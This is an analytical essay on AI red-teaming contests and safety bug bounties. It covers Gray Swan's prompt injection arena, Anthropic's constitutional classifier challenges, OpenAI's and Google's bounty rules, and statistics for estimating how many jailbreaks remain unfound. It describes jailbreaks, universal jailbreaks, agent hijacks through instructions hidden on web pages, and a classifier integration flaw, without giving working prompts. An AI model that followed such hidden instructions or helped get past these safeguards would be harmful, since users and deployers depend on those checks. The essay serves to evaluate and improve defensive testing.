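The most important difference is probably how duplicates are handled. Gray Swan removed an attempt only if its text was identical to an earlier one against the same model in the same scenario, so changing one comma made it a new attempt. A software programme would normally treat a reworded report of the same bug as a duplicate.

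Many of the 8,648 successes probably exploited weaknesses that had already been found. Thirteen models and 41 scenarios make at most 533 combinations, so at least 94% of the successes were against a combination that somebody had already broken, though some of these may have exploited a new weakness.

Repeating one method can keep the total number of successes rising in a straight line. Suppose someone needs 500 attempts to find a method that works, then succeeds once in every 20 attempts by changing the wording or moving to another scenario. After another 2,000 attempts they have about 100 more successes, and the total is still rising at the same rate, even though they have found only one method.

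The plots contain some evidence of this, since the lines for several models became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective strategy by then and were reusing it.

### How many weaknesses were there?

Dziemian and colleagues looked for reuse by searching the successful attacks for groups of very similar texts that worked in at least three scenarios. They found five groups, with 117 attacks in total. The largest had 63 attacks, all from one person, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other four groups also came from one person each.

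The contest counted those 63 attacks as 63 successes, but a developer might reasonably call them one weakness. There may be much more repetition than this, because the search could only find attacks with similar wording, and attacks that look quite different can still work for the same reason.

Many attacks also worked on models other than the one they first succeeded against. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two additional ones. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Someone who finds a way past a strong model can therefore find failures in weaker ones with fairly little extra effort.

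Zou and colleagues (2025) found that a single template, with only the request changed, worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of the scenarios on three Google models and in 33% on each of two others. If those percentages refer to all 44 scenarios, that one template produced about 96 successes.

Depending on what counts as one failure, the later contest found anything from a few dozen failures to several thousand:

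| What counts as one failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Each success with a different text | 8,648 |
| Each combination of model and scenario that somebody broke | About 380 |
| Each scenario that somebody broke on any model | 41 |
| Each broad strategy that participants used | 27 |

The figure of 380 is an estimate. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination, and the 2,679 they kept average about seven per combination. Counting 380 finds gives a yield of 1.4 per 1,000 attempts instead of 32.

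Each of these numbers may differ from the number of repairs the developers would have to make. Until someone tries the repairs, the straight lines can't show how quickly participants were finding new weaknesses or how many were left.

### Getting people to spread out

If people can choose their own targets, many will choose the easiest. Gray Swan took several steps to counter this. In the later contest, it gave the models different random names for each participant and listed them alphabetically. The first model on the list was the default, so different people started with different models. Because the names hid the models' identities, participants couldn't easily target a famous company or avoid a model with a reputation for being difficult.

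Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. The number of attempts varied more, with about 12,000 against Opus and 19,600 against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although the models had false names, people could still notice that one was easy to break and go back to it.

The 2025 contest had four weekly waves, each with new scenarios. This gave regulars a reason to return and meant that people who joined late had something new to attack. It also had several ways to win, according to Gray Swan's prize rules:

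- The 100 people with the most successes shared $45,000.
- Another $45,000 was for everyone who succeeded, in proportion to their successes.
- First successes earned bonuses of $300 each, from a pot of $25,800, which was enough for 86 of them.

The second prize gave ordinary participants a chance to earn something, but the rules set a minimum payout of $100. In Gray Swan's example, each success in the early waves would be worth $5, so someone who won nothing else would need 20 successes to be paid. They could carry a smaller sum over to a future competition. Many casual participants probably never reached the minimum.

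Each person could score toward prizes only once for the same model and scenario, which removed the incentive to keep rewording a successful attack against the same target. But it rewarded people for using one method on as many models and scenarios as possible, which may be one reason Zou and colleagues found templates that worked so widely. The bonuses for first successes gave people more reason to try targets that nobody had broken.

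Gray Swan also tried paying for originality. In a small contest linked to the 2025 DEF CON convention, it offered four $250 prizes for the attacks that most impressed a panel of judges. Using judges is probably a better way to get variety, but it would be hard to do with 62,000 successful attacks because people would have to read them all.

### Is it the model or the attacker?

Success rates in the later contest ranged from 0.5% for Opus to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this gap could be due to better attackers happening to choose Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's success rate and the number of people who attacked it, but a few very persistent people could still have affected the rates.

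The rerun is a better test because every model that could read images was tested on the same 2,679 attacks. They worked 2.5% of the time on Opus and 45% of the time on Gemini. The comparison favours Opus, since only 44 of the attacks had originally worked on it, while 344 had worked on Gemini. But Opus was still much harder to hijack if we leave out the attacks that had originally worked on each model. Even if all 344 worked on Gemini again, so did at least 36% of the rest. At least half of the 44 worked on Opus again, which leaves a success rate below 2% for the others.

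It is less certain that Gemini was the weakest model. In the rerun, 53% of the attacks succeeded against Qwen3 VL and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, both higher rates than Gemini's. Gemini's rate in the contest was high partly because of the scenarios in which the agent operated a computer, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 8.9% in the tool scenarios. A different mix of scenarios would have brought its rate closer to those of the other weak models.

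Small differences in success rate deserve even less weight. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Haiku was one of three models that had extended reasoning turned on, which can affect the rate. In the rerun, 30% of the attacks succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it.

Opus's 0.5% rate reflects only about 60 successes, so one strong participant could have changed it considerably. For example, if one person produced 20 of those successes, the rate would have been about a third lower had that person attacked other models instead.

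For the same reason, the contest's confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Dziemian and colleagues report that 4.82% of attempts succeeded in the tool scenarios, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow suggests they treated every attempt as independent. But 1,000 attempts provide much less evidence when 50 people make most of them and reuse their methods than when 1,000 people try once each.

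A model's entry date can also affect how often attacks on it succeed. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 late in the 2025 contest, after participants had spent weeks learning what worked on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3. GPT-5.1 may have had the same disadvantage in the later contest, because it joined at the start of the second main wave.

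### Newer contests

In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, participants tried to jailbreak chatbots as quickly as possible for a share of $40,000 in bounties (Dziemian, *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*). Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that participants jailbroke some open models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours of attempts, but clever participants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

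The indirect prompt injection contest has since been held regularly. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Reflection, which develops open models, also sponsors the $300,000 contest that Gray Swan launched in October, as do Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. This contest tests models inside the kind of software that runs them in real products. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic AI red teaming challenge so far, but gives no results.

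At the 2025 rate of successes per dollar, $300,000 would produce about 108,000 successes. The real number could easily be much lower. Fredrikson says that setting up an attack on an agent now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The arena's community still has about 15,000 members, but he thinks it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep people interested. The relaunched arena has beginners' challenges that stay open between the big contests, and certificates that participants can use to show their skills.

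The models on the public arena also now have their guardrails on, whereas Gray Swan asked for extra filters to be off in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied. Fewer failures for the same effort could therefore mean that the models have improved, that the filters work, or that the best attackers have stopped taking part.

Rerunning old attacks on new models would help separate these explanations, because the attackers stay the same. Dziemian and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in their contest. The attacks had a 16% success rate against it, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody had been able to adapt them to the newer model yet, so the rerun probably makes it look safer than it is. Gray Swan could also include the same old model, without filters, in each new contest. If the success rate against that model fell, the change would have to come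 from the participants or the scenarios.

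## How much remains unfound when a programme ends?

A programme that finds nothing serious may have tested a very robust model, or it may have stopped too early. Anthropic's tests of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check both requests and answers, show how hard it is to tell which. The first bounty programme on them produced no universal jailbreak in two months, but a public challenge on a later version produced one in a week.

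### Two months without a universal jailbreak

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the first programme. Participants tried to make a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. About 800 people applied through HackerOne, and Anthropic invited 405 after using an older Claude model to grade applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics.

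Applicants described themselves as newcomers, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bug hunters. Most of the people Anthropic invited had some jailbreaking experience, and a fair number hunted bugs full-time. But only about 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions they got the model to answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic told participants how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

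Participants sent in 113 reports, of which 85 were usable. That is about one usable report for every 56 hours of estimated effort. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or roughly $20 per estimated hour. No report answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. On a stricter test, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

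The result depended partly on the choice of questions. More than 30 reports passed the easiest question and only four passed the hardest, so a list without the hardest questions would have been easier to complete. The grading also had weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring reports contained related but fairly harmless information that happened to match the marking scheme.

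One report at first seemed to answer everything. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it connected the classifier to the model, which let up to 128 tokens (roughly a paragraph) through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic didn't count the report because the classifier itself had worked. That makes sense in a study of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed.

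### How do you count the hours?

Anthropic had no direct record of how long participants worked, so Sharma and colleagues estimated it from the system's logs. They divided time into blocks of equal length and counted every block in which a participant sent at least one query. They surveyed 69 participants and chose the block length that best matched the hours reported. The estimate was 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

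The measured working time depends heavily on the block length. Two queries sent at 10:01 and 10:14 count as ten minutes of work with five-minute blocks, but as an hour with one-hour blocks. Time spent planning an attack without sending anything isn't counted.

The survey corrects for this on average, but people may exaggerate how long they worked. Participants received $50 for answering, whatever number they gave, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate. Sharma and colleagues still warn that the total may be too high.

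### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives more detail on the eight-level public challenge that HackerOne described. It ran from 3 to 10 February, with a question about chemical weapons at each level. Anthropic counts 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count may be too low, because a chart on the same page gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first level.

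Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, counting a team of two as one, did so on the sixth and seventh days. One of the four used a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic started the challenge without a prize. On the third day it offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Two participants won these prizes, and Anthropic later rewarded the other two, which brought the total to $55,000.

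If the challenge had closed after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody had beaten it. According to The Decoder, when Jan Leike of Anthropic announced the first complete pass on 9 February, he said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Someone had found one by the time the challenge ended the next day.

Participants had an easier task than a real attacker in some ways. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate people who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

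### Testing the 2026 successor

Anthropic continued to pay people to attack later versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems, each tested with eight questions. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets passing answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Queries | High-risk finds | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
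|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None with as much detail as an unprotected model |
| Final system, with a check on the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row covers Anthropic's new version of the design from the original programme. Participants estimated that the four attacks that got answers to every question took an average of 27 hours to develop. However, the new version was much less strict than the original prototype, which was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The new version refused less than 0.1%.

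For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues estimated 1,736 hours of effort from logs, using five-minute blocks. The 198,000 attempts average one every 32 seconds of counted time, so some participants probably used scripts. The researchers left out people whose queries the classifiers rarely refused, because they might have joined for free access to the model. The participant who found the one high-risk attack took about 30 hours to do so.

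The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk finds per query, but it also received the fewest queries. If it were only as robust as the system in the first row, and every query had the same chance of success, there would still be about a 15% chance that it had at most one of the two systems' 14 combined finds. The final system is probably more robust, but these numbers alone are weak evidence of that.

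### What zero finds can support

Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each hour's work is independent of the rest. The probability of finding none in T hours is then exp(−λT). This probability is 5% when λT is about 3, so after a search with no finds, the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

λ = 3 ÷ T

For T = 4,720 hours, the bound is about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. If the true rate were any higher, a programme of this length would have less than a 5% chance of finding none. Because the number of hours is uncertain, so is the bound, which would be one per 1,080 hours at the low end of the interval and one per 2,470 at the high end.

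The programme's result is weaker than it may sound, because it is compatible with a full-time team of ten finding a new universal jailbreak every month. At 40 hours a week each, the team would put in 1,570 hours in about four weeks.

The same method gives a bound for each of the three tests. The bound for the public challenge uses 4.74 instead of 3, because participants found one universal jailbreak.

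| Test | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First programme | 4,720 | 0 | One per 1,570 hours |
| Public challenge | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Final system of 2026 | 1,736 | 0 | One per 580 hours |

The final system has the weakest bound because people spent the least time on it. The first two results don't show that the version in the public challenge was easier to break. If universal jailbreaks were found at the same rate in both versions, and only one was found in total, it would turn up in the public challenge 44% of the time (3,700 ÷ 8,420).

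We also can't infer from the bound how many universal jailbreaks exist. A system with one weakness that is fairly easy to find could have the same rate per hour as a system with a thousand that are each extremely hard to find.

### Why an hour of searching is not a fixed unit

The calculation treats an hour of a beginner's time like an hour of an expert's. Suppose one searcher in 100 has the skill to find a universal jailbreak and the rest cannot find one. A random group of 183 people would have about a 16% chance of including nobody with the skill, and such a group would not find a universal jailbreak however many extra hours it spent.

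Counting people instead of hours avoids the assumption that all hours are equal. If none of 183 independent participants succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1.6%, or about one person in 61. In the public challenge, four of 339 participants (1.2%) passed every level. So if the first programme had been as easy to beat as the public challenge, it could quite plausibly have ended with no successes. But this method assumes that future attackers will resemble the participants.

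There is direct evidence that a bounty may miss universal jailbreaks. During its bounty, the third system in the table received 569,000 queries, and no attack drew answers that matched an unprotected model's on all eight questions. One version of the abstract for *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes that system as production-grade and cites this result. But Cunningham and colleagues note that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

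The assumption of a constant rate also fails because people learn, and someone's fiftieth hour is usually more productive than their first. In the public challenge, all four complete passes came in the last two of the seven days. If each pass had been equally likely to come on any day, the chance of that would have been less than 1%. Participants had to get through the earlier levels, and they presumably learned something from each one. More people may also have joined, or worked harder, after Anthropic announced the prizes.

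For the same reason, 4,720 hours of work by 183 people is not equivalent to the same total from five people. The active participants in the first programme averaged about 26 hours. In the later tests, people who found universal jailbreaks for the first system reported spending 27 hours on average, and the only universal jailbreak for the second system took a reported 100 hours. If everyone had stopped after 26 hours, they might have found none of these, however many people took part. In practice, some people surely worked much longer than the average, and it would help to know how many passed 100 hours.

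A change to the system can make earlier testing almost irrelevant. For example, when Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5, previous tests no longer covered the whole system in use. The new classifier might be stronger in every respect or have weaknesses of its own.

Summaries can also make it unclear which version a result applies to. When Anthropic introduced the 2026 system, it wrote that people had found one universal jailbreak in its bounty on the first generation of classifiers. This matches the public challenge but not the earlier programme, so a reader could easily attribute the result to the wrong version.

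Finally, a count of zero depends on who judges the reports. SecurityWeek covered another claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, but Anthropic rejected the claim, saying that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic may well have been right, but an outsider can't check a count of zero without seeing the reports the company rejected.

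### Estimating what nobody has reported

When a programme has produced many finds, the share of reports that repeat earlier ones indicates how much is still unfound. If nearly every new report is a repeat, there are probably few common failures left, but if nearly every report describes something new, many failures are still unfound.

Suppose the cookery company from earlier receives 200 valid reports, and its staff sort them into 60 types of failure. Thirty types appear once, ten appear twice, and the other 20 account for the remaining 150 reports.

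The Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next report will be of a new type. It divides the number of types seen only once by the number of reports, which here gives 30 ÷ 200 = 15%. The reasoning is to treat a randomly chosen report as if it had arrived last. It would have been of a new type only if no other report shared its type, which is true of 30 of the 200.

So the known types account for about 85% of what searchers like these would report. The searchers have probably found a smaller share of the types themselves, because the missing ones are likely to be rare.

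The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimate for the number of types. If f₁ is the number of types seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, then the number nobody has seen, f₀, is on average at least:

f₀ = f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

In the example this is 30² ÷ (2 × 10) = 45, so the estimated total is at least 60 + 45 = 105 types. The searchers have then found at most 57% of them.

To derive the formula, suppose reports of each type arrive independently, with an average of λ reports for a given type over the programme. The probabilities of seeing that type zero times, once and twice are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ) ÷ 2. Adding each of these over all types gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that, for these expected values, f₁² is at most f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁² ÷ (2f₂).

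The two sides are equal only if every type is equally easy to find. Real failures differ greatly in how easy they are to find, so the true total is usually higher than Chao's estimate. The estimate also changes a lot with a few reports. If staff had seen only five types twice, rather than ten types, the estimate would be 150 instead of 105.

These numbers can help the company decide whether to continue. If the 45 missing types share the 15% equally, another 200 reports would reveal about 22 of them. At $500 for every valid report, each new type would cost about $4,500, compared with about $1,700 for each of the first 60. That might still be a good price if the new types were serious, but neither estimate measures how serious they are.

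The estimates are also useless for very rare finds. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak, so the Good–Turing chance that the next one would be new is 1 ÷ 1 = 100%. The first programme produced none, so the formula would divide zero by zero and give no estimate.

### Planting faults to measure the search

Besides attracting searchers, planted faults can help a company learn more from a search with few finds.

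Suppose the cookery company plants 20 faults, and searchers find 12 of them (60%) and 30 real faults. If they also found 60% of the real faults, there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total, and 20 are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by releasing marked fish and checking what share of a later catch has marks.

Twenty planted faults give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the share of faults that searchers can find runs from about 36% to 81%, so there could be from 37 to 83 real faults, with between seven and 53 still unfound.

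Planted faults can also help interpret a count of zero. Suppose a company plants five universal jailbreaks and its searchers find no real ones. That result is very weak evidence that none exist if the searchers also missed all five planted ones. If they found all five, at 95% confidence they had at least a 55% chance of finding any other jailbreak of the same difficulty (0.55⁵ ≈ 5%).

Anthropic's installation mistake served as an accidental planted fault. At least one person exploited it to produce what looked like a universal jailbreak, so the participants could find one kind of serious flaw. It would be useful to know how long the mistake was in place and how many others came across it without noticing.

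The method only works if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. If searchers are twice as likely to find a planted fault as a real one, finding 60% of the planted faults means finding only 30% of the real ones, and the estimated total in the example rises from 50 to 100. A company will struggle to plant faults that are as hard to find as a universal jailbreak it has never seen.

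A programme could instead use real failures that are already known. 0DIN tests new models against every jailbreak that has worked before, and it claims it already had 11 for Fable 5 when the reported jailbreak made headlines. 0DIN is a bounty programme, so it has an interest in showing that jailbreaks are common. Retesting old jailbreaks shows which still work, but it can't by itself show how many new ones are possible.

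To estimate the total number of jailbreaks, the company would have to see how many of the 11 known ones a separate group rediscovered. Suppose a new group finds 12 jailbreaks, including three of the 11. It has found about 27% of the known jailbreaks, which suggests a total of 12 ÷ 0.27, or about 44. This assumes that the new group hasn't heard about the old jailbreaks and that the two groups don't tend to find the same easy ones. If both groups do find the same easy ones, the true total will be higher.

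### Where the estimates go wrong

All these methods need a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same failure. Ecologists can usually agree on whether two fish belong to the same species, but for AI models the analyst has to choose the categories. The cookery company's 200 reports could lead to any of these results:

| How staff sort the reports | Types seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Chao's estimate of the total |
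|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By broad strategy | 20 | 2 | 2 | 1% | 21 |
| By specific weakness | 60 | 30 | 10 | 15% | 105 |
| By wording | 180 | 170 | 5 | 85% | 3,070 |

A company could use the first row to argue that its search was nearly complete, and a critic could use the last to argue that much remained unfound. Similarly, a contest can keep adding successes at a steady rate if it counts every new wording as a separate success. To avoid this problem, the company should choose its categories before it looks at the results.

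Copying causes a different problem. It makes the search look more complete than it is, because the methods assume that reports arrive independently. Suppose participants use a chat channel to describe ten of the 30 types seen once, and one other person copies and reports each of them. The company now has 210 reports, with 20 types seen once and 20 seen twice. Although nobody has found anything new, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 15% to about 10%, and Chao's estimate of the missing types falls from 45 to ten.

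Paying only the first finder has the opposite effect. People who suspect someone has already reported a failure have little reason to write it up, so the company receives fewer duplicates than searchers find. In the extreme case, it would get exactly one report of each of the 60 types. The Good–Turing estimate would then be 100%, and Chao's formula would require dividing by zero. Quick repairs also reduce duplicates.

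There is no reason to expect the effects of copying and missing duplicates to cancel out. A company could get better data by recording which earlier report each duplicate matches and by paying a small amount for duplicates. But paying $50 for each one, for example, would give people a reason to copy reports they had seen elsewhere. The company would need to limit payment to duplicates that arrived before the first report became public, and ask participants how they had found them.

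## How do rules on scope, access and disclosure change what is tested?

Most participants in a bug bounty look for failures the company will pay for, so a failure outside the rules can go unreported however many people take part. An estimate of what remains undiscovered therefore covers only the kinds of failures people were looking for. The company also chooses who may take part and what they may publish, which affects who else can learn from the results.

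### What OpenAI's public programme covers

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty mainly covers harmful actions rather than harmful text. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser and the programming tool Codex among the products covered. OpenAI pays for attacks that make an agent leak a user's private information, and for ways to evade an account ban or bypass controls on automated use. Staff can move reports of ordinary security flaws to the security bounty.

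According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a reported flaw must be one that an attacker could use to cause material harm, and there must be clear steps for fixing it. OpenAI's stated goal is "to reward for bug fixes". This excludes reports that staff can't act on, but also those from people who know that something went wrong but not why. A user whose agent sends a strange email may suspect a hijacking, but would have to work out the cause before they could expect a reward.

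Searchers must also use their own test accounts as the victims, which protects real users. But a test account usually lacks the years of email and shared documents in a real one, so failures that depend on this data are harder to find.

OpenAI's examples of jailbreaks it won't pay for are mild, such as getting a model to use rude language. Paying for these would probably bring in thousands of unimportant reports. But the exclusion also covers serious jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay for unlisted flaws case by case, but only if they lead directly to user harm and have a definite fix. Someone who gets a model to help with a large cyberattack may well be paid nothing, unless OpenAI is running a private campaign on cyberattacks at the time.

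Google's program has a similar scope. It pays up to $20,000 for failures such as an AI system taking harmful actions or leaking a user's data, but nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Someone who finds a serious jailbreak for either company's models might do better to sell it to Mozilla's 0DIN.

People can still report jailbreaks to OpenAI, but without payment. In a late 2025 version of its security rules, OpenAI directs them to a separate form and extends its safe harbour to research on model issues, provided the research follows its policy. That should reassure people who test for jailbreaks out of curiosity, but it gives people who depend on bounties no reason to start testing for them.

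### One product and five questions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) has much narrower rules. Participants could test GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop. They had to find a single prompt that, in a new chat, would get the model to answer five questions about biological safety without triggering moderation.

A narrow target makes a result easier to interpret. Suppose 100 people search for ten hours each and find nothing. If they all test the same product and subject, the 95% upper bound on the rate of finds is one per 333 hours (1,000 ÷ 3). If they spread their time evenly over ten combinations of product and subject, the bound for each combination is ten times higher, at one per 33 hours.

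The results of a bounty with a narrow scope apply only to the target tested. A jailbreak that fails in Codex Desktop might work on the ChatGPT website, where the filters could be different. It might also work on questions about chemistry, which OpenAI had included in the GPT-5 programme the year before. When OpenAI made the programme permanent in July 2026, it named the models to test but no particular product, so the scope may now be wider.

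A company can also direct testers' efforts without excluding anything from the bounty. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's security bounty will include short campaigns with separate bonuses for people who test new features. Testers can still be paid for flaws they find elsewhere.

### Why ask for a universal jailbreak?

HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* explains that universal jailbreaks let attackers bypass a model's safeguards consistently. The test for universality is a fixed list of questions, and a longer list is harder to pass. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of working on each question has a 33% chance of passing a five-question test (0.8⁵) and an 11% chance of passing a ten-question test (0.8¹⁰). GPT-5.5's five questions may therefore have been an easier test than GPT-5's ten, unless OpenAI chose harder questions for GPT-5.5.

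Rules that require a universal jailbreak give people little reason to look for narrow ones, although an attacker who needs five answers could use five different prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had a separate prize for using multiple prompts, but the GPT-5.5 rules offer only smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion.

The rule about moderation could also hide real failures. If the moderation system flags a chat only after the model has answered, the attacker still has the answer, even if they lose the account.

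Anthropic asks for universal, detailed jailbreaks, and pays more the more detailed and accurate the answers are. This gives searchers more reason to report a partial success than a pass mark would. But the questions are all about biology, so the programme provides little evidence about other dangers.

### Does a failure have to happen half the time?

OpenAI rewards agent hijacks only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Suppose an attacker hides instructions on a popular web page that agents read a million times. If the instructions work in 1% of runs, they hijack about 10,000 agents but don't qualify for a reward. An attack that works half the time on a page that agents read 1,000 times would qualify, though it hijacks only about 500.

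The rule makes triage much faster. If an attack works 50% of the time, a triager who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 1% of the time, the triager needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance, which takes five hours at one minute per try.

Even so, it can be hard to tell whether an attack meets the threshold. If staff run each attack 20 times and accept those that work at least ten times, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will pass 24% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will fail 13% of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a number of runs, so a searcher with a borderline attack can't be sure how staff will test it.

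The 50% rule may have exceptions. The forum post quotes OpenAI's instructions on Bugcrowd, which allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the searcher can show that the result was not a fluke. It is unclear how this fits with the 50% minimum, and someone who has read only the announcement might not report a serious flaw.

The post calls for a much lower threshold, or even a single success, because a terrorist would need a dangerous answer only once. This argument is good when applied to dangerous jailbreaks, but weaker for hijacks with minor consequences. If one success were enough, a searcher could make 10,000 attempts and claim a reward for the only one that worked. A better rule would account for how often the failure is likely to happen in real use and how much harm it would do each time.

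### How instructions affect the results

How a company describes the task may also affect what people find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some organisers asked for any kind of bad behaviour, while others listed categories of harm and defined each one.

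The researchers then tested how much such differences matter. They took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and Gray Swan had written for people. An AI model rewrote each set nine times, to ask for each of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at each of three levels of detail, from the general category to one specific example. This produced 45 versions.

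The same AI model wrote 100 attacks for each version and refined them against five target models, which made 22,500 in total. Another model graded the responses on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success. After technical failures, 20,812 attacks remained.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| General category of harm | 18.3% |
| Narrower type of harm | 16.1% |
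| One specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The most effective level of detail in the instructions depended on the subject. For autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% with the general category to 15.3% with a specific harm, and for physical harm it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm can cause a well-guarded model to refuse, while vaguer requests avoid this.

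The kind of harm an organiser asks people to test can affect the success rate of attacks almost as much as which model they attack. In Feffer and colleagues' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplies them by 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeed at first, these changes would raise the rate to about 20% and 21% respectively.

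The evidence about examples and definitions is less certain. Both came from the original five sets of instructions and, judging by the averages, only about two of the five had examples and about two had definitions. Those sets may have worked better or worse for other reasons. The statistical tests also treat the attacks almost as if they were independent, although they came from just 45 versions of the instructions. Feffer and colleagues found the main patterns again with a stronger model as the attacker, but they used the same five sets of instructions.

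A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean better coverage. General instructions may lead to milder attacks that succeed more easily, and the grading combines harms of very different severity.

The experiment didn't involve people, who might respond differently. A person can ignore a badly written brief and follow a hunch, but is less likely to do so if the hunch can't earn a reward. A bounty programme could test this by giving half its participants a brief with examples and the other half a brief without them, then comparing how many different failures each group found.

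Feffer and colleagues argue that organisers should publish their instructions along with their results, because the design of a programme largely determines what gets tested. If organisers asked only about biology, readers can infer almost nothing about psychological harms from the fact that nobody reported any.

### Who may take part?

When Anthropic expanded its invite-only programme in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers for safety flaws in chatbot answers, according to Axios. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now take applications for their jailbreak programmes all year round. The change at OpenAI was gradual:

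| | GPT-5 programme | GPT-5.5 programme | Continuing programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 25 August to 15 September 2025 | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | Open since July 2026, with no closing date |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | GPT-5.6 and later models |
| Challenge | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | Five questions on biology | A set challenge on biology |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

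Applying has probably become easier too. For the GPT-5 programme, applicants had to describe their track record and write a 150-word plan. OpenAI now asks for their name, affiliation and experience, and people who applied for the GPT-5.5 programme don't have to apply again. Someone who hears about the programme late can still join, which was impossible once a three-week window had closed. But OpenAI still decides whom to admit and may reject people without relevant experience.

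Anthropic says in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it made one of that year's programmes invite-only so that staff could respond to reports quickly. Slow responses are one of the main complaints of people who hunt for software bugs, so a smaller programme may be more pleasant for those who get in.

Safety is another reason, since a successful entrant in a biology programme ends up with dangerous answers and a company would want to know who that person is. Anthropic also gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers, which could attract people who just want to use the model. The programme also aims to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects attacks. This is easier with a list of known attackers, because staff can check how many of them were detected.

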